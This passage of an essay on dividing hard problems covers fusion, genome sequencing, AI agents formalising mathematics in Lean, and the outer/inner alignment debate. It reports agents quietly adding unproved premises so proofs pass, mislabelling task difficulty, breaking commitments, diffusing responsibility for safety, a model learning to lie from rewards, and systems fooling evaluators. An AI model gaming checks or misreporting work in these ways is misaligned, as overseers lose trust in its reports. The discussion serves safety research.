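After the campaign ended in September 2012, the designers aimed for an implosion that they understood and that performed close to simulations (Edwards, 2014). They strengthened the early part of the X-ray pulse, called the "foot", which made the capsule's surface more stable but compressed the fuel less. These "high-foot" shots produced up to ten times the yield of the earlier ones, and in 2013 one released more fusion energy than the kinetic energy of the imploding fuel. This was still far from ignition, but it gave the designers a more reliable starting point.

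The remaining improvements came from several parts of the experiment. Rosen (2014) reported that hohlraums with less gas and shorter laser pulses gave a better-understood X-ray drive, and that diamond capsules had produced more than three times the yield of the 2012 plastic ones after only two shots. Kritcher, a lead designer of the later experiments, explains in a set of slides that these designs raised the pressure but left too little energy in the hot centre, so the team moved to larger capsules. A shot in August 2021 released about 1.35 megajoules. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules.

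The fusion energy released was about one and a half times the laser energy, against the original goal of five to ten times. The physicists who had expected the facility to ignite were eventually right, and they had used their codes to find the correct general route. But they had misjudged their room for error, which depended on how the parts behaved together.

### The blank stretches of the human genome

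The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, also met a problem its method could not solve, but it excluded that problem from the part it promised to finish. The genome has about three billion letters, and the machines of the time could read only 500 to 800 in a row. The project cut DNA into pieces of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 letters, copied each piece in bacteria, and mapped their order. It divided the pieces among 20 centres in six countries, mostly by chromosome. Each centre broke its pieces into short fragments, read them, and used their overlaps to reconstruct the sequence.

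Under this division, it was clear what each centre needed and what it had to deliver. A centre needed the map to find where a piece belonged, and it had to deliver a sequence with no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Neighbouring sequences had to match where they overlapped, apart from ordinary differences between people's DNA. A mistake in one piece did not affect the others, and a centre could finish its share without waiting for the rest.

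The method failed on long repeats. Around the *centromere*, where the two copies of a chromosome join before a cell divides, a unit of about 171 letters may recur thousands of times with very few differences. A stretch of three million letters would contain about 17,500 copies. A 700-letter fragment covers four of them and fits equally well in thousands of places, so reading more fragments with the same machines, however many, would not show where it belongs. Bacteria also often copied such stretches inaccurately.

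The consortium therefore set out to finish the *euchromatin*, the loosely packed part of the genome that contains most of the genes. The 2001 draft had about 150,000 gaps, and *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) reported 341. Of these, 308 were in the euchromatin and totalled about 28 million letters. The other 33 were in the tightly packed, highly repetitive regions and totalled nearly 200 million. Together, the gaps made up between 7 and 8% of the genome. The public files marked them with runs of the letter N, so anyone using the sequence could see where letters were missing.

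Announcements for the general public were less careful. In April 2003 the project's leaders declared it complete, and few newspaper readers would have learned that one letter in thirteen was missing.

Nurk and colleagues reported in *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) that they had filled the gaps. They used one kind of machine that read about 20,000 letters at a time with very few errors, and another that read more than 100,000 less accurately. A read of 20,000 letters covers more than a hundred copies of a repeated 171-letter unit, which is often enough to include a rare difference between copies that shows where the read belongs. They also chose a cell line whose two sets of chromosomes were almost identical, so they did not have to separate a mother's version from a father's. The finished sequence had 3.055 billion letters, nearly 200 million of them new, and included 99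 newly predicted genes for proteins. It lacked the Y chromosome, whose sequence other researchers completed in 2023.

Some errors lay outside the declared gaps. A 2013 edition of the reference sequence contained false second copies of several genes on chromosome 21, including *KCNE1*, which affects heart rhythm. Software that compared a patient's DNA with the reference could not determine which copy a fragment matched, so it could miss real mutations. The people who assembled these regions thought the sequence there was finished, so they included no run of Ns to warn users.

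### Who could keep working, and at what cost

Leaving gaps in the human genome sequence worked well because most users did not need the missing parts. Someone studying a gene on chromosome 7 could use its sequence in 2004, and filling in the centromere 18 years later did not change that gene. The gaps mainly hindered people who studied centromeres and other repetitive regions, who had to wait for better machines or work with fragments.

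Climate modellers could not leave a blank, because a coupled model cannot run without a value for the heat entering every patch of sea at every step. Flux adjustments let researchers studying crops, rivers and coasts start using long projections years before anyone had removed the drift. But those projections contained an error of unknown size. In the one model where Gregory and Mitchell measured it, the error was about 30% of the warming. Adjustments also made it easier to put off work on clouds. They left the hard parts of modelling the atmosphere and ocean unsolved and moved them into a correction at the sea surface.

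In the fusion campaign, the laboratory trusted its codes enough to design targets and instruments before the laser existed. That trust also made a tight deadline seem reasonable, although about half of the three years of experiments went on installing and testing equipment, according to the *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*. Getting 92% of the way to ignition would not have been useful. Losses multiply, so if one flaw leaves 18% of the yield and a second, independent flaw leaves half of what remains, the result is 9%. But each shot tested the whole system in a fraction of a second, and the results showed unmistakably that the prediction was wrong. Climate modellers can't test a projection for the next century this way.

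Openness helped most where users could tell from it which results to rely on. The Ns marked the place and approximate size of each gap, and a geneticist could easily check whether a gene lay next to one. A flux adjustment had a stated size in watts at each point on the map, but no one could work out from it how much of a projected warming to distrust. Physicists had considered the tent and recorded its effect as minor, so a list of known gaps would have left it out. They found its true effect only when they re-examined it, after the yield had failed to match their simulations.

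## Does division work when a machine checks each part?

Each genome centre could tell when its piece was finished. Mathematicians have an even stricter test in the *proof assistant*, a program that checks a proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The most widely used is Lean, which dates from 2013.

A large Lean project usually starts from a *blueprint*, a plan that lists the definitions and lemmas (intermediate results) leading to the final theorem and shows which depend on which. Somebody writes each lemma's statement in Lean and puts the placeholder "sorry" where its proof should go. Others can then use the lemma as if it were proved, while Lean keeps track of which lemmas still lack proofs. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a programme manager who sets out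 the architecture while people around the world "fill the holes".

Suppose three people want to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Their blueprint has four lines:

1. n³ − n is divisible by 2.
2. n³ − n is divisible by 3.
3. Any number divisible by both a and b is divisible by ab.
4. Therefore n³ − n is divisible by 6.

Anyone can write the proof of line 4 on the first day, by applying line 3 with a = 2 and b = 3. Lean accepts it without a warning, because warnings appear only on lemmas that contain "sorry" themselves. But a command that lists what a proof depends on shows that line 4 still depends on something unproved. The first person proves line 1 by noting that n and n³ are both even or both odd. The second factors n³ − n into (n − 1)n(n + 1), three consecutive numbers, one of which must be a multiple of 3. The third person can't prove line 3, because it is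 false. For example, 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. Line 3 becomes true if a and b have no common factor. Once the third person adds that condition, Lean accepts a proof of line 3 but rejects the old proof of line 4 until somebody also shows that 2 and 3 have no common factor.

None of the three had to read, understand or trust the others' proofs. A lemma's formal statement is a complete specification, because its hypotheses list everything the lemma needs and its conclusion states everything it proves. The Mars orbiter's navigators also had a written specification, but nobody checked the file they received against it. Lean does this check every time the proof of one lemma uses another.

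Of the four conditions for a real division, Lean enforces the logic and the local checking, and it lists anything still missing. It cannot check whether the parts are easier than the whole. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019), van Doorn presented a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. His library included an axiom from which any statement follows, so that users could leave out proofs. The theorem compiled with its entire difficulty openly assumed through that axiom.

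### A theorem in 500 articles

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone by one of the 24. A collection of transformations like this is a *group*, and finite groups break down into *simple* ones roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called *sporadic groups*. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reports that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages.

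So many people could work separately because they shared an assumption, which Testa (2026) sets out in lecture slides. Suppose the list is incomplete, and let G be the smallest simple group missing from it. Every smaller simple group is then on the list, so all the proper subgroups of G are built from known pieces. Each paper could assume this. The argument assumes most of the classification while proving it, but it isn't circular. It is sound for the same reason as Abadi and Lamport's "always" promises, with group size taking the place of time.

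In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that G must have an even number of elements. G therefore contains an *involution*, an element that undoes itself when applied twice. Later papers split the problem by which elements commute with an involution. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein laid out a 16-step programme for the rest.

The cases also had to cover every possible G, and mistakes in that coverage could pass from one paper to another. Thompson (1974), in *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI*, admitted that he had missed a group in earlier work, so the list in his main theorem was one entry short. He filled the gap and found that nothing else in the series had to change.

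The *quasithin* case, which roughly covers groups resembling small groups of matrices over number systems whose size is a power of 2, had a larger gap. Geoffrey Mason had announced a solution, and Gorenstein relied on it when he declared the classification complete in 1983. But Mason's manuscript of about 800 pages was unfinished and had serious gaps, and he never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired a smaller omission, which came from a miscalculated value for one of the sporadic groups.

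For 21 years, mathematicians could cite a theorem that had no complete proof. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats the classification as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus in such work. Specialists on other cases had little reason to read Mason's manuscript, and in ordinary mathematical writing a citation looks the same whether the result has been proved or only announced. In Lean, a "sorry" would have marked the gap in the quasithin case from 1983 to 2004.

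### Dozens of agents and a 40-year-old gap

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the whole classification, after its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 43.1 million lines of code, 2.05 million declarations and 715 papers and books in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

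机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press, describes how the team mapped the work into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents claimed tasks from a shared list, and an agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another. Early on, agents asked to prove a statement sometimes proved a version with an extra premise instead. The report compares this to showing that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean correctly accepted these proofs because their conclusions followed from their premises. But nobody had proved the extra premises, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on such results.

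UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes the same habit. While double-checking an agent's work on a paper about rounding errors, a programmer found extra hypotheses in some of the theorem statements. When asked to remove them, the agent tried to derive them from the original hypotheses and sometimes got stuck. In both projects, the agents turned an unsolved part of their task into an interface assumption, and their work still passed its local check.

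On 13 October Axiom's agents produced code as fast as ever but finished only one milestone. The remaining tasks were too large, each containing many unsolved problems, and nobody could tell from the number of new proofs how much work was left. Axiom split the tasks into smaller ones and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result it needed.

The published papers also had faults. According to Axiom, most were misprints, errors in tables or forgotten hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. One concerned the book by Aschbacher and Smith that had closed the quasithin gap. A lemma there states that two quantities are equal, but the agents found a group for which one is 1 when it should be 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team had to extend an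 earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

The most serious problem concerned the *unbalanced group theorem*. Every finite group G has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written O(G). The elements that commute with a given involution t in G form a subgroup C, which has its own odd part O(C). *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines G as unbalanced if O(C) is not contained in O(G) for some choice of t. The theorem classifies such groups, and the whole classification depends on it.

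John Walter's 1986 proof assumed that a certain operation always takes a group in a particular family to another group in that family. The agents found that it takes the group PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. Axiom consulted Solomon and Richard Lyons, who had both worked on the original classification. The agents then filled the gap by proving a new result, using an idea Solomon had published in 1976. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that did not need the new result.

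The classification and the unbalanced group theorem were both true all along. Specialists evidently had better grounds for believing the result than for believing every step, perhaps because decades of searching had turned up no new groups. Even so, some of the most closely studied papers in algebra still contained 34 noteworthy problems. The two described here both involve a claim that a later step relied on, but they were chosen because they are interesting, so they are weak evidence of where the other 32 lay.

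### How agents divided Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic had published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a month earlier. Its agents worked from 7 to 17 August 2026, following a simplified version of the proof by Wiles and Taylor. Humans wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Lean checked every proof in those attempts as strictly as it did later, so local checking was not enough by itself. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues built so that agents could reuse one another's results (*Prove2Me*, 2026). It kept a single graph of every statement and what depended on it, with a searchable plain-language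 description of each statement. It also stored statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent using a lemma needed only its statement. This is an unusually pure form of Parnas's information hiding.

In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the unit of work was a "card" holding one statement and, eventually, its proof. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and this caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewing a lemma that another had labelled as a few days' work asked how the proof would go, and noticed that the suggested proof relied on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project had rated at months. There was a shortcut for the special curve that Fermat's theorem needs, but not for the lemma as stated. The card had moved a months-long problem into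 a task marked "days", and Lean could not have flagged this because both statements were well formed.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Working time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| What a person must read to trust the statement | One line | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

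In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the proof with the new model took 30 hours. The special platform was evidently not essential, though a shared record of the project may have been. Because the second run used a newer model and far more agents, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from better organisation.

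### The lines that people still have to read

The last row of the table shows what Lean cannot check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition still compiles, because Lean requires only that a statement make sense.

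A mistake like this would soon be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. Errors that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone makes a slip in defining "simple group", so that no group satisfies the definition. Then it is trivially true that every simple group is on the list, whatever the list contains, and the classification can be proved in a few lines.

For Fermat's theorem, an automatic comparison confirmed that the agents had proved the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts check. The classification of finite simple groups needs definitions of sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Axiom's statement takes them from an AI-written library, and the Xena post says its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right, according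 to the post. If a definition gave the wrong group instead of a real sporadic one, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

This reasoning works for omissions but not for surplus entries, because a theorem with an extra entry in its list would be slightly weaker but still provable. An independent version of the definitions would help detect such an entry. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves their sizes, so someone could now prove that these groups match Axiom's.

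Readers can also misjudge which theorem a piece of code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed it did. A proof assistant does not check this interface between the paper and its code.

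Lean has also had a bug in its kernel, the small program that performs the final check. Anthropic guarded against such bugs by running two independent checkers on the Fermat proof. Neither checker could have caught a wrong definition, because both would have read the same one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing would more likely do lasting damage.

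### When agents divide a program

Software teams rarely have contracts as complete as a Lean statement. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents cope without them, using more than 600 tasks based on real open-source projects. In each task, two agents work separately to add different features to the same program, but they can message each other. Either feature can be built alone, but the two may clash, for instance by changing the same function in incompatible ways. Tests written by experts then check whether both features work in the merged program.

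On average, success was 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent built both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on only about a quarter of the tasks. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong. Agents also broke clear commitments or held false beliefs about what their partner was doing. Communication reduced direct conflicts in the code but did not improve the success rate, which suggests that the agents mostly settled who would edit which lines and could still disagree about what those lines were for.

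Newer models have since replaced these, and the agents that formalised Fermat's theorem could cooperate. But the kind of task also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using models from three companies on four sets of tasks. Some teams had a coordinator, some talked as equals, some did both, and some had no contact between agents.

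| Finding | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, team with a coordinator | 81% better |
| Step-by-step planning, all kinds of team | 39% to 70% worse |
| Errors, agents without contact | 17.2 times as many |
| Errors, team with a coordinator | 4.4 times as many |

One analyst can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. The planning tasks, however, involved making objects in a game, where each step uses up materials that later steps may need, so dividing the plan separated the steps that depended most on each other. Teams also did little better than a single agent, or did worse, once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may not hold for later ones, but Simon's account of near-decomposability would predict the contrast between the two kinds of work.

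### Borrowing a correct compiler

A task that resists division can sometimes be made divisible. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a case in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini had 16 AI agents write one from scratch, with none managing the others. An agent claimed a job by writing a small file that named it, so that the others would choose something else. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000.

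At first this worked well, because the agents had a large collection of small test programs and each could pick a different failing test. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which amounts to one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so running sixteen agents was no more useful than running one.

Carlini's remedy was to use GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel correctly. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was outside the selection. If it failed, the agent could narrow the search by compiling some of the selected files with GCC instead.

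Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files and the new compiler mishandled ten of them. Compiling everything with it would always fail, without showing which files were responsible. A random selection of 50 files would avoid all ten about 60% of the time. If a selection contained only one bad file, halving it six times would be enough to find it. Agents with different selections would mostly find different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Using GCC for the other files therefore gave the agents partial feedback, like the click that Simon's defective safe gives at each correct setting.

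Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents needed another method to find those pairs. The compiler eventually built a version of Linux that could boot on three kinds of processor, although it still needed GCC for one early stage of booting an ordinary PC. Carlini could divide the task this way because a complete working compiler already existed. A team writing the first compiler could not have used this method.

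### Everyone's job

Some properties, often including safety, belong to no single part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected the problems they met.

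Neither group chats nor having the agents criticise each other's work reliably helped. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. This is probably because a safety lead has to raise problems, which nobody in a group chat is obliged to do, and a specification gives each agent something definite to compare its work with. Pratt & Whitney did much the same when it put a new team in charge of the loads from a broken fan blade. A specification still covers only the dangers its writer thought of.

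### Goals that nobody has written down

In every successful case, someone had settled what would count as success before the agents started. Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of Fermat's claim for more than three centuries. Specialists knew the list of finite simple groups long before Axiom's agents proved it complete. Carlini could compare his compiler's output with GCC's. Given such a target, local checking explains much of the success. It let dozens of agents build on one another's results without trusting them, and it stopped plausible but wrong arguments from spreading through thousands of others. The agents still needed a shared map of the work, as Anthropic's failed first attempts showed, and someone to notice when a task that looked small was actually large.

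Suppose a hospital asks a team of agents to make its emergency department run better. One agent redesigns the rota, another redesigns the admission forms, and each can check its own arithmetic. To test the combined result, the hospital might define "better" as an average wait below 30 minutes. The agents could meet that target by advising more patients to go elsewhere, and every check would pass. Whoever chose the definition would have taken on the hardest part of the job, perhaps without noticing. The definition resembles the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem, except that the hospital has no list of 26 known groups to compare it with. To check it, the hospital would have to ask doctors and patients, including those who went home untreated.

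## What did splitting alignment into separate problems achieve?

Like the hospital with its 30-minute target, people who train AI systems have to turn what they want into something a computer can score. Even if they succeed, a system that scores well in training may have learned to pursue something other than what the score measures. Since 2019, many alignment researchers have treated these as two separate problems.

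### A gap on each side of the objective

The usual definitions of outer and inner alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Programmers of a modern AI system choose an objective, which is a formula for scoring behaviour, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between that objective and what the programmers intended. The trained system can itself become an optimiser, which searches through possible plans for those that rate highly on some internal objective. *Inner alignment* means closing the gap between that internal objective and the one used in training.

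Their example is a system trained to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. It gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A system that learns to head for red things gets the same scores as one that learns to head for doors, so training in those mazes can't distinguish the two, however long it continues. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system that heads for red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

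The outer team's job is to deliver an objective worth pursuing, and it assumes that the trained system will pursue it. The inner team assumes that the objective is a good one and works on getting the system to pursue it. If both succeed, the system does what its programmers intended. But some work is assigned to neither team, such as choosing the training mazes. Adding blue doors to them would probably fix the fault without any change to the scoring formula.

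Hubinger and colleagues also left open the possibility of avoiding the inner problem by preventing trained systems from becoming optimisers at all. Developers need to solve both problems only if they cannot reliably do that.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the split turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. He was criticising a plan to write an objective that captures what people want very closely, train a system on it, and get the system to care about nothing else. A system that cares only about its score has a reason to look for any plan that scores highly, including plans that exploit mistakes in the scoring.

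In Turner's example, a system is supposed to make diamonds, and a simulated expert estimates how many each plan will produce. The system gains by fooling the expert if its goal is high estimates rather than diamonds. Suppose the expert wildly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who submits ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of including such a plan. A system that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand of them, and will choose one because they have the highest scores. The outer team therefore has to make fewer mistakes as the inner team gets better at its job.

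Turner also thought the split rests on a misunderstanding of what a training score does. The score gradually changes the system's internal workings, and it need not describe the goal the system ends up with. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that is only a step towards standing. Turner would therefore ask which sequence of rewards produces a system that cares about people, without requiring the rewards to define caring.

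Turner's evidence included human beings. The brain has circuits that reward eating sugar, for example, but people do not live to maximise the output of those circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is certainly not maximising it. By the 2019 definitions, human values are a failure of inner alignment, yet they are the only human-compatible values known to exist. Turner guessed that this argument should shift the odds against the split by a factor of only about two.

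His case against the three-step plan is convincing, but it does not show that alignment is easier without the plan. He thought the main unsolved problem was predicting how training shapes what a system cares about, which is the original problem before it was split. He said he would become more pessimistic about his approach if it yielded no tested new insights within about a year. Some readers drew the opposite lesson from the same premises, reasoning that if the objective does not determine what a system ends up wanting, developers have even less control than they thought.

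### Weaker readings of the same words

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave outer alignment a narrower meaning in 2021. He assumed low stakes, meaning that a small number of the system's decisions can't matter much. Developers can then keep scoring its recent behaviour and retraining it, so that if it begins to pursue the wrong thing, they can correct it before much harm builds up. Under that assumption, a good objective is nearly enough. The assumption fits a system that issues small refunds but not one that runs a nuclear reactor. Christiano's version clearly leaves out decisions that could be catastrophic the first time, and that clarity is an advantage. He kept a demanding standard for inner alignment, saying in an interview that he would aim for a system that does no optimisation beyond pursuing the objective. Turner singled out that remark for criticism.

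Defenders of the split point out that developers can directly set a reward but not a system's values, and that theorists already know a good deal about rewards. Turner answered that being able to control a quantity does not make it the right one to study. He agreed, though, that rewarding wins is a sensible way to train a chess program, because the rules determine who has won.

In correspondence with Turner, Hubinger accepted a much weaker reading. For example, a trainer might watch a system through a window and press a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. A convincing display in the window could fool the trainer, but on the weaker reading this does not matter if the training has produced a system that wants gold coins. Hubinger still expected that developers would in practice have to guard against being fooled. Turner objected far less to this version, so part of the dispute was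 over what "objective" meant. One side took it to mean a target the finished system would pursue with all its ability, and the other took it to mean a tool for shaping the system during training.

Other researchers use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" only as a checklist for finding faults in a proposal, and think it would be a mistake to assign them to separate teams. A system might also turn out well without either one, if an error in the objective and an error in what the system learned cancel each other. Climate modellers know that relying on this is risky, because correcting only one of two cancelling errors makes a model worse.

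By late 2025 Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was using the terms more broadly. Outer alignment now meant the problem of overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, which proposals such as debate aim to solve, and inner alignment meant the problem of how a system's training generalises to new situations. He considered current models quite well aligned but expected the problem to become substantially harder, partly because people can still easily recognise today's misbehaviour. Critics replied that each aligned model can help to align the next, slightly more capable one. This argument by induction needs every step to succeed, and Hubinger's main worry was that a misaligned model would help to design its successor and align it to itself.

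In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, the safety researcher David Dalrymple explained the character of recent models without using the distinction. He thinks that training on written principles makes models wiser, while rewards from automatic checkers taught OpenAI's o3 to lie. This is close to Turner's view that rewards shape a system without specifying its goals. Dalrymple conceded that his evidence for the models' wisdom came from long conversations with them and that he could not pass it on.

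### Giving one part to an established field

Splitting a problem can be worthwhile even if it makes the parts harder, as long as an established field can take on one of them. Alignment researchers do not agree on what their problem is, so they cannot easily hand part of it to a newcomer. Mathematicians and computer scientists, by contrast, cooperate on very hard problems because they agree on what counts as a solution.

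Suppose researchers divided alignment between two teams. The first team builds a system that accepts any formula for scoring text between 0 and 1, and produces text that scores at least as well, on average, as anything a human organisation could write. The second team writes a formula that captures what people value. Joining the two would give a system that proposes plans people would endorse. Because a human could have written "do nothing", the system's plan must score at least as well as doing nothing, which provides a kind of safety margin.

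The first task resembles work that computer scientists already do, and they could pursue it without settling any question of ethics. But the safety margin depends on the formula. If the formula omits some kind of harm, a plan that causes it can still score higher than "do nothing". The text might also affect its readers in ways the formula does not score. The division leaves most of the difficulty in the second task, and unlike the problem to which Ribet reduced Fermat's Last Theorem, that task has no established field to work on it.

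### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the problem into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit. This can work even if nobody understands the system's inner workings.

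For a warehouse robot, the world model might include how quickly the robot can brake and an assumption that people move no faster than two metres per second. The specification might forbid the robot to touch anyone while it is moving. The proof would then cover every situation the model allows, but not one in which a child runs faster than the assumed limit.

The paper gives examples of possible uses, which vary enormously in what they ask of the first two parts.

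| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | Same behaviour, no listed security flaws | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Screening orders for DNA | Reject sequences usable for pathogens or toxins, accept useful ones | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Diagnosing patients | Precise diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and its environment |
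| Stabilising the climate | Stable climate and healthy ecosystems | The climate under every planned intervention |

Both entries in the first row are close to ordinary mathematics, although Dalrymple and colleagues note that even "same behaviour" can be hard to define when the two programs have different structures. The world model in the last row would be a better climate model than any built so far.

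The first two parts also depend on each other. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, one needs to predict what will happen to the people who follow it, which takes a very detailed world model. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would instead require a reliable way of reading its beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm may work in normal conditions but fail once a capable system optimises against it, as Turner objected. Learning the specification from human behaviour does not remove the problem, because most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences, however much researchers collect.

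The verifier has the best prospects of the three. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. The paper predicted that AI would take over much of the labour of proving, and the machine-checked proofs of 2026 support this for mathematics. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining difficulty lies in the other two parts. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified code show the same weakness on a small scale.

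### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that nobody could build an accurate enough world model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone has to estimate ε, though, and past errors are a poor guide when powerful AI is itself changing the world, as Dalrymple and colleagues say we should expect.

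Its second answer is that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a system could do harm with a model that covers only its own plan, whereas a guarantee needs a model of every way harm could happen. A model inside an AI system may also be unreadable. The paper itself expresses doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable.

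For people, it suggests a cautious substitute, in which the model lists a range of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities and the verifier has to prove the system safe for all of them. This is sound if the range is wide enough, but if the range is very wide, almost no system could be proved safe. For example, if it includes readers misinterpreting any sentence in the most dangerous way, no advice would pass.

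The third answer is the most persuasive. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. The paper also recommends checking the model's assumptions while the system runs, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over if one fails. The backup is needed because some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, cannot safely switch themselves off.

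*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach against objections from Andrew Dickson, Zac Hatfield-Dodds and others. In the discussion that followed, a commenter called it "risible" to claim that useful specifications and models were feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second complaint is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and an operator would learn from monitoring that it no longer is. But the word "guaranteed" invites the misunderstanding. A challenge that is harder to answer, from the same discussion, is how anyone could soundly model human psychology or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. If the plan was to use AI only on tasks where such proofs are possible, the critic asked, what share of economically valuable work would that be?

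Dalrymple later estimated, in the Cognitive Revolution interview, that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one answer would be acceptable. For example, engineers might ask a sealed-off system to design a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules until only one design remained. The system could supply or withhold that design, but it could not hide a message in it. If this rough personal estimate is about right, the strictest form of the plan would exclude some nine-tenths of the economy, including most work that consists of talking to people.

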